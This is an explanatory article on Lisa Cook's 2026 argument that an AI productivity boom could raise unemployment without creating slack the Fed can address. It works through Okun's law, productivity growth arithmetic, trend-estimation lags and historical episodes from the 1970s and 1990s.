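# Reading rising unemployment during an AI productivity boom: Lisa Cook's argument and what it means for the Federal Reserve

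## What Lisa Cook said in February 2026

Lisa Cook is a member of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and an economist who studied innovation for two decades before joining it. On February 24, 2026, she spoke about artificial intelligence and jobs to the National Association for Business Economics in Washington. When unemployment rises, the Fed usually cuts interest rates so that people spend more and firms hire again. Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, said that if AI keeps making the economy more productive, unemployment could rise while growth stays strong, and the rise "may not indicate increased slack". Lower interest rates might then be unable to reduce unemployment without also adding to inflation.

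Every part of that claim is conditional. When Cook spoke, the latest US unemployment rate was 4.3%, slightly below December's 4.4%, so she was describing a rise that might come later. Her remarks matter because the right interest rate depends partly on what caused the unemployment, and the single unemployment rate in a monthly jobs report doesn't show the cause.

### The Fed's goals and the meaning of slack

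Congress has told the Fed to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, which economists call the dual mandate. The law also names moderate long-term interest rates, but the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, an introduction for the public, explains that these tend to follow once the other two goals are met. The governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents vote on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The FOMC aims for inflation of 2% a year, as measured by the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, but has no numerical target for employment. The St. Louis Fed's *How Does the Fed Interpret and Pursue the Dual Mandate?* (2026) explains that the highest level of employment the economy can sustain shifts with demographics, immigration and technology,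 and that no one can measure it directly.

The federal funds rate affects the economy by changing how much people and firms want to buy. When the FOMC lowers it, mortgages and car loans get cheaper, share prices tend to rise, and investment projects that looked slightly unprofitable become profitable. Households and firms spend more, and businesses hire to meet the orders. Raising the rate does the reverse. This is demand-side policy, which changes how much spending there is but has little effect on whether a worker's skills suit the vacancies on offer. New spending mostly raises output while firms have idle workers and machines, but once they do not, they compete for the same workers and materials, and much of the spending goes into higher wages and prices.

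Slack is that spare room, the workers and capacity that stronger demand could put to use without pushing inflation up. The European Central Bank's *What is economic slack?* (2018) gives idle factory machines and people who cannot find a job as examples, with weak demand as the usual cause. Economists often measure slack across the whole economy by the output gap, which is actual output minus potential output, as a percentage of potential output. Potential output is the most the economy can produce without rising inflation. It assumes a normal level of work, and the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Potential GDP and the Output Gap* (2021) excludes what the economy could produce if everyone worked eighteen hours a day. An economy with potential output of 100 and actual output of 98 has a gap of −2%, and a negative gap indicates slack.

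The corresponding benchmark for the labor market is the natural rate of unemployment, or u\*, which is the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation. It is above zero even in good times because some people are always between jobs or looking for a first one. It can rise if structural unemployment rises. Structural unemployment persists even when demand is adequate, because workers' skills, locations or occupations don't match the available jobs. Brookings' *What is u\*?* lists technology among the things that can change the natural rate. Nobody can observe the natural rate, and estimates differ. Kugler (2025), in *Assessing Maximum Employment*, compared several methods while serving as a Fed governor. Most estimates for the end of 2024 were between 4.1% and 4.3%, but one was about 5%.

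Those differences matter when a bad jobs report comes in. Suppose unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.5%. The Fed can't tell from that figure alone how much of the unemployment is slack, because that depends on the natural rate. If the natural rate is still 4.2%, 1.3 percentage points are slack, and a rate cut could do a lot of good. If the natural rate has risen to 5.3%, only 0.2 points are slack, and a cut large enough to bring unemployment back to 4.3% would push it a point below the natural rate and raise inflation.

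The similarly named neutral rate, or r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Policymakers need an estimate of it to judge whether the rate they have set is high or low. Cook raised it as a separate issue in the same speech because heavy spending on data centers and chips may have temporarily pushed it up.

### From AI to a trade-off for the Fed

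Cook's reasoning starts from labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. When she said "if AI continues to raise productivity", Cook assumed that AI was already raising it. On the same day, her colleagues Susan Collins of the Boston Fed and Tom Barkin of the Richmond Fed told a conference that AI was not behind the recent surge in productivity, though both thought it could add to productivity later, according to the Boston Fed's *Fed presidents* (2026). Barkin credited low staff turnover and automation that firms had begun to buy about three years before, when they feared running short of workers. The boom in Cook's argument was mostly still to come, since she said in the panel discussion after her remarks that AI might take five to ten years to appear in economy-wide productivity statistics, as Curran (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven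 Job Loss*.

In such a boom, Cook argued, output could grow briskly while churn in the labor market raised unemployment. AI may take over work before firms have created new jobs, leaving more people looking for work. Others may stop looking, which would lower labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are seeking one. Nearly three weeks earlier, on February 4, Cook (2026) had made the same point in *Economic Outlook*, telling the Economic Club of Miami that job destruction might come before job creation. She added that the costs of AI investment might also arrive before the productivity gains that would help hold prices down. Axios' *Top Fed official sees "cautious optimism" in economic impact of AI* (2023) covered an earlier speech in which she weighed AI's promise against its threat to workers.

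Cook cited falling demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent college graduates as evidence that the transition had begun, at a time when some employers were giving AI the tasks of entry-level staff. She also noted, as grounds for optimism, that 60% of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. That is good evidence that new kinds of work appear over eighty years, but it gives little idea of how long a programmer who loses a job next year would have to wait for one of them.

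Cook departs from the usual reading of unemployment by arguing that a rise might not mean more slack. In the usual reading, which Kugler has stated, higher unemployment signals that more people are available to work, and so more slack. But people can be available and still not fit the openings. Suppose a company lets a hundred programmers go because AI now writes its code, and the vacancies in the same city are for nurses and electricians. A rate cut would lead people to spend more, and employers would seek even more nurses and electricians and pay them more. Few of the programmers would be back at work any sooner. Cook did not use the terms "structural unemployment" or "natural rate" in the speech, but in those terms she was saying that the natural rate might rise along with unemployment. She had used similar words about slack and demand-side policy in Miami, but there she was discussing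 consumers' gloom, which she did not take as a sign of slack that the Fed could tackle.

Strong growth alone does not show that an economy has no slack. Suppose output and potential output both start at 100. Over a year, output grows by 3%, a good pace for the United States, but potential grows by 4% because AI has made workers more productive. Output is now 103 against a potential of 104, a gap of about −1%, so the economy has slack. In that case, some of the unemployed could go back to work if demand were stronger, and a rate cut would be appropriate. Cook's use of "may" allows for this possibility. She did not estimate how much of the unemployment would be slack.

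If most of it were not, the Fed's two goals would pull apart. Usually they agree, because weak demand raises unemployment and lowers inflation, and a rate cut helps with both. In Cook's scenario a cut would help employment only at the price of more inflation, and the Fed has one main instrument for two goals. The FOMC's stated policy for such conflicts is what the St. Louis Fed describes as a "balanced approach": the committee considers how far the economy is from each goal and how long the return to each is likely to take. When Cook spoke, inflation was the more obvious miss. PCE prices had risen by an estimated 2.9% over 2025, and in Miami she had called the risks tilted toward higher inflation. (She was still on that side in the fall: Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*, noted that she had joined a unanimous vote in September to raise rates.)

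Cook left a role for monetary policy but suggested that education and workforce policies might suit the problem better because they are more targeted. She did not name any programs.

She also said that it was too soon to see AI's effects in the aggregate, and that overall unemployment was low and layoffs were subdued. The unemployment rate was 4.3%, compared with an average of 6.2% over the fifty years before the pandemic, a figure she had given in Miami. A week before the Washington speech, another governor, Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, had described unemployment as broadly consistent with what many estimate to be its long-run level. On that view, there was little excess unemployment in February 2026 to attribute to AI, weak demand or anything else.

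### How others reported the speech

The day before Cook's speech, a report on the economic risks of AI from a little-known firm, Citrini Research, had shaken the stock market. On the day she spoke, Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, appeared by video at a Boston Fed conference. His prepared text, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller, 2026), dealt with the Fed's own use of AI, but he also called the Citrini report's picture of employment "kind of an overstated thing," according to Curran.

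Cook and Waller disagreed less than Asia Business Daily suggested in the headline of *Fed Weighs AI's Impact*, which set the two governors against each other. Derby reported for Reuters that Waller rejected the idea that AI would do everything and leave people to staff the drive-through window at McDonald's. Waller expected people to eventually use the tool well, though he acknowledged that workers might find it "unsettling". Cook was also optimistic about the long run, but her argument concerned the years before it. Waller did not comment on monetary policy that day.

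Some news coverage dropped Cook's qualifications. Bloomberg's headline, that the Fed may not be able to counter "AI-Driven Job Loss", keeps her "may" about the Fed's powers but drops her "if" about the job losses, although Curran's story quotes the full sentence. Longport's translated headline, *Federal Reserve Governor warns*, went further and referred to "the unemployment wave caused by AI", at a time when unemployment was 4.3%. Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026) opens by stating that AI "has triggered" a generational shift in the labor market. Cook said that we "appear to be approaching" one, though she also said there was evidence of a start. The news aggregator Ground News presented the stronger wording as Cook's own warning in *Federal Reserve governor warns AI could lead to rise in unemployment rate* (2026). The financial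 news site investingLive did keep a caveat, listing "too early to see AI effects in the aggregate" among its opening bullet points.

A second story from the Korean outlet Asia Business Daily, *Even If AI Pushes Unemployment Higher, the Fed May Not Cut Rates*, had a headline that reads like a forecast of Fed decisions, which Cook had not offered. Its text correctly reported her key point, that higher unemployment might not mean more "economic slack". The outlet's roundup of the same day replaced that phrase with "economic downturn", which changes her argument. A downturn means output is slowing or shrinking, while slack means output is below what the economy could produce. It is close to a truism that rising unemployment in a strongly growing economy may not signal a downturn, and nothing about interest rates follows from it. Cook's claim was that more spending might not be able to put the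 unemployed back to work.

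## How output can grow while unemployment rises

Growth and unemployment usually move in opposite directions, because firms that sell more tend to hire more people. In Cook's scenario, unemployment rises despite strong growth. That can happen because firms can also raise output by getting more from each hour of work.

### Splitting growth into productivity and hours

A country's output equals the number of hours people work multiplied by what they produce in an average hour. When the changes are small, the growth rates simply add up:

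output growth ≈ labor productivity growth + growth in hours worked

Output growth is, by definition, productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026) breaks growth down this way. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, the output of American businesses outside farming grew by 2.7% a year. Productivity contributed 2.3 points of that and additional hours only 0.4.

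If productivity grows faster than output, total hours worked have to fall. But faster productivity growth doesn't determine how fast output will grow. A firm whose costs fall may cut its prices and sell much more, and its owners and staff may spend their higher incomes elsewhere. If productivity grows by 3.5%, hours would rise by about 0.5% with output growth of 4%, but fall by about 0.5% with output growth of 3%, which is still a good year by American standards.

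Total hours worked can fall without anyone losing a job. If all workers shared a 0.5% cut equally, a forty-hour week would shrink by twelve minutes. Calculating the change in employment from the change in hours therefore also requires knowing how the average workweek changed.

### From jobs to the unemployment rate

Suppose output grows by 3.0% over a year, productivity grows by 3.5% and the workweek stays the same. Employment then falls by about 0.5%. The effect on unemployment also depends on the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The table starts with a labor force of 10,000 people and an unemployment rate of 4.3%, the rate when Cook spoke.

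| | Labor force | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 9,570 | 430 | 4.3% |
| A year later, if the labor force grows 0.3% | 10,030 | 9,522 | 508 | 5.1% |
| A year later, if the labor force shrinks 0.6% | 9,940 | 9,522 | 418 | 4.2% |

Employment falls by 48 in both cases. When the labor force grows by 30, the number of unemployed people rises by 78, the sum of the lost jobs and the added workers. When the labor force shrinks by 60, the number of unemployed people falls by 12. The change in the unemployment rate, in percentage points, is roughly the labor force's percentage growth minus employment's percentage growth. That gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points in the first case and −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 points in the second.

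A shrinking labor force can therefore keep displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks because a machine or program now does the work, from raising the unemployment rate. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, counts people without work as unemployed only if they are available for a job and have actively looked for one in the past four weeks. Workers who expect to be recalled from a layoff don't have to search. A programmer who loses a job to AI and gives up applying is soon no longer counted as unemployed. If all 48 people in the example did so, and nothing else changed, the unemployment rate would stay at 4.3%.

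The labor force can also shrink because more people retire or fewer immigrants arrive. Employment may then fall because employers can't find staff. So a drop in employment alongside low unemployment could reflect displacement, but it is poor evidence for it.

Something close to the table's last row happened in the United States in 2026. Between January and July, employment fell by 920,000, or 0.6%. The labor force fell by 1.37 million, or 0.8%, and the unemployment rate went down from 4.3% to 4.1%. Judged by the unemployment rate alone, the labor market had improved slightly. By September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Summary Table A*, employment was back just above its January level and most of the fall in the labor force had reversed. Some of the dip may have been noise, because the figures come from a survey of about 60,000 households and the agency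 does not regard a monthly change in employment as statistically significant unless it reaches about 650,000.

### Okun's law

The growth identity divides up growth that has already happened. To predict unemployment from growth, economists often use Okun's law, a rule of thumb that the American economist Arthur Okun set out in 1962. In a common modern version, unemployment falls by about half a percentage point for each point by which a year's output growth exceeds the growth of potential output:

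change in the unemployment rate ≈ −0.5 × (output growth − potential output growth)

Growth has to be compared with potential growth because the economy must expand just to keep unemployment steady. If the labor force grows by 0.3% a year and output per hour rises by 2%, total output has to grow by about 2.3% for the unemployment rate to stay the same.

An extra 1% of output lowers unemployment by about half a point, rather than a full point, because firms don't meet all their new orders by hiring the unemployed. They also lengthen shifts and keep existing staff busier, and some of the people they hire weren't looking for work. This figure is an average of past experience and varies between countries and periods. Okun's own estimate was closer to 0.3 points.

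If output grows by 3% and potential output grows by 2%, the rule predicts that unemployment will fall by half a point, from 4.3% to 3.8%. If AI has raised potential growth to 4%, the same 3% growth is a point below potential, and the rule predicts that unemployment will rise to 4.8%.

Suppose unemployment rises to 4.8% in a year of 3% growth. An economist who still believes potential growth is 2% would have expected unemployment to fall to 3.8%, and may conclude that something has gone wrong in matching workers to jobs. An economist who believes potential growth is 4% would have expected the rise and would attribute it to slack, because the output gap has widened, as in the earlier example of output at 103 and potential at 104. But the rule treats the natural rate as fixed. If the natural rate has also risen, as Cook's argument implies it might have, part of the increase in unemployment is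 not slack.

Okun's law can also be applied to the 10,000 people in the table. If the whole 3.5% gain in productivity is lasting and the labor force grows by 0.3%, potential output grows by about 3.8%. Output growth of 3.0% is 0.8 points short of that, so Okun's law predicts that unemployment will rise by 0.4 points, half the rise in the table. The table's figure is higher because it assumes that the workweek and productivity growth don't change. Firms that are short of orders often keep some staff on with less to do, so part of the shortfall appears as shorter hours or weaker productivity.

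With the labor force shrinking by 0.6%, potential growth is only about 2.9%. Output keeps up with it, so the rule predicts almost no change in unemployment, even though employment has fallen just as much. That prediction is right if the missing workers have retired or left the country. If they stopped looking because they couldn't find work, stronger demand might bring some of them back, so the calculation has understated both potential output and slack.

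### The third quarter of 2026

The same steps apply to the latest US figures, but different versions of those figures are inconsistent with each other. The best-known figure is for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI build-out and software spending had lifted.

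An annual rate is what growth would be if one quarter's pace continued for a whole year. GDP was about 1.1% larger in the third quarter than in the second, which would compound to 4.3% over four quarters. Brown's figures show slower annual rates in the preceding quarters, including 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so growth over the full year was well below 4.3%.

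Productivity figures usually cover the nonfarm business sector, which makes up roughly three-quarters of GDP. The sector excludes farms, government, nonprofit institutions and people employed directly by households. Statisticians value much of what governments and nonprofits produce at what it costs, mostly in pay, so output per hour there would be a poor indicator of technological change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported these growth rates for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter.

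| | From the previous quarter, at an annual rate | From a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Labor productivity | 4.9% | 2.4% |

Many reports give the yearly productivity gain as 2.1%, the preliminary estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The agency raised it to 2.4% in December, mainly because output was higher than first estimated.

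The identity holds within each column, but not across columns or between GDP and nonfarm business figures. Subtracting the yearly productivity gain of 2.4% from GDP growth of 4.3%, for example, would give hours growth of 1.9%. With an unchanged workweek, that would mean about 3 million more people at work, in a year when nonfarm businesses added almost no hours. Most of the error comes from comparing one fast quarter with a whole year. Nonfarm business output grew at a 4.9% rate in the quarter but 2.6% over the year. The difference in coverage matters less here, though GDP grew more slowly than nonfarm business output in that quarter, at 4.3%.

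The yearly column is the better guide to unemployment because it smooths out swings between quarters. Output grew by 2.6% and productivity by 2.4%, so hours grew by 0.2%. The average private-sector workweek was 34.2 hours in July 2025 and 34.3 hours a year later, so the number of people working in these businesses hardly changed.

The labor force needs more care. The published figure fell by a million between September 2025 and September 2026, or 0.6%, exactly the decline in the second case of the worked example. But the match is an accident of measurement. In January the agency adopted new population estimates that contained fewer men of prime working age and more women over 65. The change cut the measured labor force by 1.4 million and measured employment by about as much, although nobody had left a job. The agency left the 2025 figures as they were, and its February 2026 issue of *The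 Employment Situation* explains that anyone comparing across the break should subtract the effect. With that correction, the labor force grew by about 0.4 million, or 0.2%. (The fall in the first half of 2026 was a separate matter, since the January and July figures both use the new estimates.)

Reporters can miss this. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the last year, but the new population estimates alone lowered it by more than that.

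Unemployment fell slightly, from 4.4% in September 2025 to 4.2% a year later, although hours and the labor force both grew by 0.2%, which should have kept it about level. It fell because employment grew faster than the labor force. In the household survey, which covers the whole civilian economy, employment rose by about 0.9 million, or 0.6%, after the same correction. Some of those jobs were probably in parts of the economy that the productivity figures leave out, such as nonprofit hospitals. Health care as a whole had been adding about 36,000 jobs a month in the year before July. Sampling error may also account for some of the difference.

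Productivity grew quickly over the year, and output grew just fast enough for hours to hold steady. If productivity had grown by 3.5% and output growth had been unchanged, hours would have fallen by about 0.9%. If employment across the economy had fallen by as much while the labor force still grew by 0.2%, the unemployment rate would have risen by about one percentage point.

The quarterly column looks more like the start of Cook's scenario, with very fast growth in output and none in hours. If potential output grows by 2% a year, GDP growth at a 4.3% annual rate exceeds it by 2.3 points. Under Okun's law, that should lower unemployment by about 1.2 points over a year, or 0.3 points over three months, but unemployment was 4.2% in both June and September. Potential growth of 4% would fit better, as the predicted fall would then be less than a tenth of a point. Three months is a short test,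 though, because hiring often follows output with a delay and a jump in productivity may not last. The estimates were also unsettled, as the agency raised its first figure for the quarter's productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9% about a month later.

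## How to judge whether faster productivity growth will last

Cook's argument assumes that productivity growth is fast and will stay fast. A short burst raises potential output once, while a rise in trend productivity growth, the part that lasts after short-run swings fade, keeps adding to it every year. Economists have usually needed several years to tell the two apart.

Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggested that productivity growth of 4.9% could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 despite strong GDP growth. The arithmetic works for one quarter, but a surge that fades can't hold down hiring for long unless output slows too. A similar surge faded a year earlier. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualized productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%. Growth then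 fell to 1.6% in the next quarter and 0.8% in the one after, according to *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech by St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026). The agency must have lowered the 5.2% figure since March, because in its December release it described 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020.

### Why recognition takes years

In *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) calls this the recognition problem. He told a conference in Reykjavík in May that yearly US productivity growth has swung between about −2% and 7%. The trend was around 3% from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s and again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and around 1.5% at other times. A 1.5-point change in the trend is therefore easy to miss when yearly figures can differ by several times as much.

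Some of the swings in productivity growth come from firms keeping underused staff during slumps, and others come from measurement errors. Statisticians calculate output per hour from separate figures for spending, prices and hours, all of which can contain errors and be revised.

A common way to estimate the trend from such data is the Kalman filter, a statistical method for separating a signal from noise. In its simplest form, an economist adjusts the old estimate by a fraction of each year's surprise:

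new trend estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual growth − old estimate)

The gain is the fraction of the surprise that the economist treats as lasting. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, used a gain of 0.115 for yearly data. Suppose the trend has been 1.5% for a long time and then jumps to 3%. For simplicity, assume actual growth is exactly 3% every year from then on.

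| Year after the jump | Actual growth | Surprise (points) | New trend estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.50 | 1.67% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.33 | 1.83% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.17 | 1.96% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.92 | 2.19% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.50 | 2.56% |

The estimate doesn't get halfway to the true growth rate until the sixth year, and real data are never this smooth. If growth in the second year were 0.5% instead of 3%, the estimate would fall back to 1.54%, almost where it started.

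A larger gain would make the estimate adjust faster, but also react more to temporary swings. With a gain of 0.22, the estimate would be more than halfway to the new trend after three years. But a single unusual year of 5% growth would raise an estimate of 1.5% by almost 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points at a gain of 0.115. The best gain depends on the size of the trend's typical yearly change relative to a typical temporary swing. A gain of 0.115 is right if that ratio is about one to eight. Nobody knows the ratio well, and Edge and colleagues mention one study whose range of plausible gains included zero.

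Professional forecasters have been about as slow as the formula. Williams compared its results with the forecasts that government and private economists published at the time, and the two moved closely together. So the economists who were late to notice past changes were about as cautious as the noise in the data justified, and not necessarily careless.

### How a wrong trend becomes a wrong output gap

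If economists misjudge how fast potential output is growing, their estimate of its level becomes less accurate each year. Suppose output and potential output both start at 100. Potential output grows by 3% a year, but economists believe it is growing by 2%, and actual output grows by 2.5%. After three years, output is 107.7 and potential output is 109.3, so the economy has slack of about 1.4%. The economists think potential output is only 106.1, so they believe the economy is running 1.5% above its potential. They would probably advise the Fed to raise interest rates when it should be cutting them.

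In August 2026 the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz measured such errors for Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*. They compared the first estimate of the US output gap with the current estimate for 111 quarters since 1993. The average revision, up or down, was 1.2 percentage points. That is larger than the gap in the earlier example, where output was 103 and potential was 104, and by Okun's law it corresponds to about 0.6 percentage points of unemployment. In 21 quarters, almost one in five, the first estimate put output on the wrong side of potential.

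The errors also lasted for years. From 2002 to 2014, every first estimate put output too low relative to potential, by 1.5 points on average. For the next five years, the first estimates were too high. They were too low again in 2021, when they showed slack as inflation took off, although current estimates put output above potential. Random errors would have averaged out over a few quarters, but these persisted because each new estimate of the gap used much the same estimate of the trend as the last one.

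The comparison is imperfect because most of the first estimates came from the Fed's staff, while the current ones use the Congressional Budget Office's figures for potential output, so some of the revisions reflect differences between the two institutions. The current estimates may also change again, but neither point makes a first estimate look more reliable.

### The slowdown of the 1970s

Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and economists took most of the decade to accept it. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, estimated trend productivity growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, according to Edge and colleagues.

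Policymakers who overestimated potential output saw slack that was not there, so they kept interest rates too low and inflation rose. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that this misjudgment was the main cause of the decade's inflation. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, Orphanides (2000) tested whether the Taylor rule, a well-regarded formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, would have done better. With the data officials had at the time, the rule would have produced interest rates not very different from those the Fed chose. The formula was little help because the estimate of slack was badly wrong, so Orphanides and others have looked for rules that depend less on such estimates.

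Musalem points out that Fed officials also blamed inflation on oil prices and other causes outside monetary policy, so they might have kept rates low even with better data. Ending the inflation took very high interest rates and a severe recession.

Cook also worries that the Fed could see slack that is not there, but the cause would be different from that in the 1970s. Potential output was then growing more slowly than officials thought, whereas an unnoticed AI boom would make it grow faster than they thought. That alone would lead the Fed to see too little slack and keep rates too high. Cook's warning applies if the natural rate of unemployment also rises. If the Fed missed both changes, the two errors could partly cancel out.

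### The boom of the late 1990s

In 1996 unemployment was about 5.5% and starting to fall, and Fed staff thought that anything lower than 5.5% to 6% would push up inflation. Wages were accelerating, but prices were not. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed chair, told the FOMC in September that the only explanation was that productivity was "rising a lot faster than our statistics indicate" (quoted in Wolman 2026, *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*).

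If pay per hour rises by 4% and output per hour by 1%, labor costs per unit of output rise by about 3%. Firms must then raise prices or accept lower profits. In 1996 profits were strong and inflation was steady, so output per hour had probably risen by more than 1%. Greenspan also thought that workers' fear of losing their jobs to automation was making them ask for smaller raises, which would let unemployment fall further before inflation picked up.

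Later revisions supported the first part of this reasoning. The first figures showed productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later. The revised figures show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Part of the problem was that statisticians did not count software as investment until 1999. That change and others raised average productivity growth for 1989 to 1995 from 0.89% to 1.40%, as The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows. The Congressional Budget Office still estimated the trend at 1.2% in early 1997, and its estimate did not reach 2.3% until 2000.

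During the best-known recent productivity boom, unemployment fell to 4.7% by the end of 1997 and about 4% by 2000, with low inflation. This shows that the rising unemployment Cook described isn't the usual result of faster productivity growth, although AI may replace more workers than the computers of the 1990s did.

Greenspan's insight led the Fed to leave interest rates alone rather than cut them. It held its rate at 5.25% through 1996 despite calls for an increase, and raised it to 5.5% in March 1997. After subtracting inflation, the rate was around 3% that year. The Fed cut the rate to 4.75% in late 1998, but that was a response to Russia's debt default and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund. It then raised rates six times in 1999 and 2000, by 1.75 points in all.

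The Trump administration has instead said that Greenspan fueled the boom by keeping rates low. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the economist Dario Perkins called this "a rather distorted version of what actually happened". Musalem attributes the low inflation of those years partly to expanding world trade, improving government finances and a recession in Asia that cut commodity prices, and says that such forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction.

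Al Broaddus, then president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that productivity growth might be speeding up but thought this called for higher interest rates. People who expect to be richer want to spend some of the money now, before the economy can produce the extra goods. Rates have to rise to make them wait, so the neutral rate goes up.

Whether Greenspan's argument or Broaddus's matters more depends partly on whether people expect the boom. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) simulated ten years in which productivity grew by an extra percentage point a year. When the gains surprised everyone each year, inflation fell and the central bank's rule implied an interest rate about 0.75 percentage points lower. When everyone expected the gains from the start, the rule implied a rate about 0.5 percentage points higher. Waller had suggested that the result might weaken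 if many households could not borrow against future income, but adding such households to the model did not change the direction of the result. Many people already expect large gains from AI, so the present looks more like the second case than 1996 did.

### What AI has contributed so far

US productivity has grown faster since 2023, but whether that growth is unusually fast depends on which periods are compared. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a San Francisco Fed report, puts growth in output per hour at 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It was 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004. Nonfarm productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, barely above its average of 2.2% since 1947. An economist who estimated the trend at 1.5% at the start of 2023, and applied the formula above to three and a half years of 2.5% growth,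 would now estimate it at only about 1.85%.

Some economists instead estimate the probability that the economy has switched from a slow-growth period to a fast one. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) found a 57% probability for the end of 2025 using labor productivity, but only 21% using total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is what remains after accounting for the equipment and other resources workers use, and economists treat it as a rough measure of better technology and methods. Musalem reports that St. Louis Fed staff, using a related method, got 25% for early 2026. The San Francisco Fed's model also gave mixed signals on data ending in 1997, when a boom was under way, so mixed signals now don't rule out a boom. But a temporary pickup could produce the same signals, so the resemblance to 1997 is only weak evidence of a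 lasting one.

Li also broke down the growth since 2023. Investment in equipment and more intensive use of existing workers and machines together contributed 1.3 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity grew by 0.7%, a little faster than the 0.5% of 2005 to 2022 but far below the 2% of the earlier boom. More intensive use is the least likely of these to last, because there is a limit to how hard people and machines can work.

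The timing makes AI investment an unlikely cause of the initial pickup. Productivity growth rose after 2023, while spending on AI-related equipment, software and research jumped only after 2024, according to Money and Banking. Workers could have been using chatbots before that spending jumped, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But by the highest St. Louis Fed estimate that Cecchetti and Schoenholtz cite, workers used AI for only 5.4% of working hours in late 2024. To add one point a year to productivity growth over 2023 and 2024, AI would have had to make the work done in those hours almost 40% more productive. That is possible for some tasks but seems high as an average.

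Industry data give slightly more support to the view that AI is raising productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), found that productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI. But AI use explained only about 3% of the differences between industries in how much their contributions to national productivity growth had changed since before the pandemic. Manufacturing's contribution, for example, had risen more than that of the information industry, where AI use was higher. Li, using slightly later data, found that of the four sectors with the highest AI use, only professional services had increased its contribution more than other industries.

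Stephen Brown of Capital Economics drew a stronger conclusion from the information and communications industry, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. "AI is making a large contribution to productivity growth," Brown wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. Output per worker did rise, but that alone doesn't show that AI was the cause. Brown thought that firms' earlier job cuts probably reflected too much hiring during the pandemic.

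AI has clearly added to demand. A company building a data center hires electricians and buys chips, steel and power equipment long before the center starts operating. By early 2026, AI-related investment was contributing about one percentage point to GDP growth, almost as much as similar spending did at its 1999 peak. Rising share prices for AI companies have also made households wealthier and encouraged them to spend. So fast GDP growth in 2026 doesn't by itself show that potential output is growing faster. For now, AI may be using up slack faster than it creates new capacity.

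### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI won't raise productivity. Firms may have to retrain staff, rewrite software and reorganize their work before a new technology makes them more productive, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm reorganizes around AI and overstate it afterward. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a day, and it assigns five of them to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 95 units with the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops by 5%, because the statistics leave out the value of the redesign. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make 110 units a day. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, but the new method is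 only 10% better than the old one.

The early part of the curve looks the same if the project fails, because a firm that spends a year on a useless redesign also produces 95 units. Low productivity growth during heavy AI adoption could therefore mean either that a boom is coming or that the effort was wasted.

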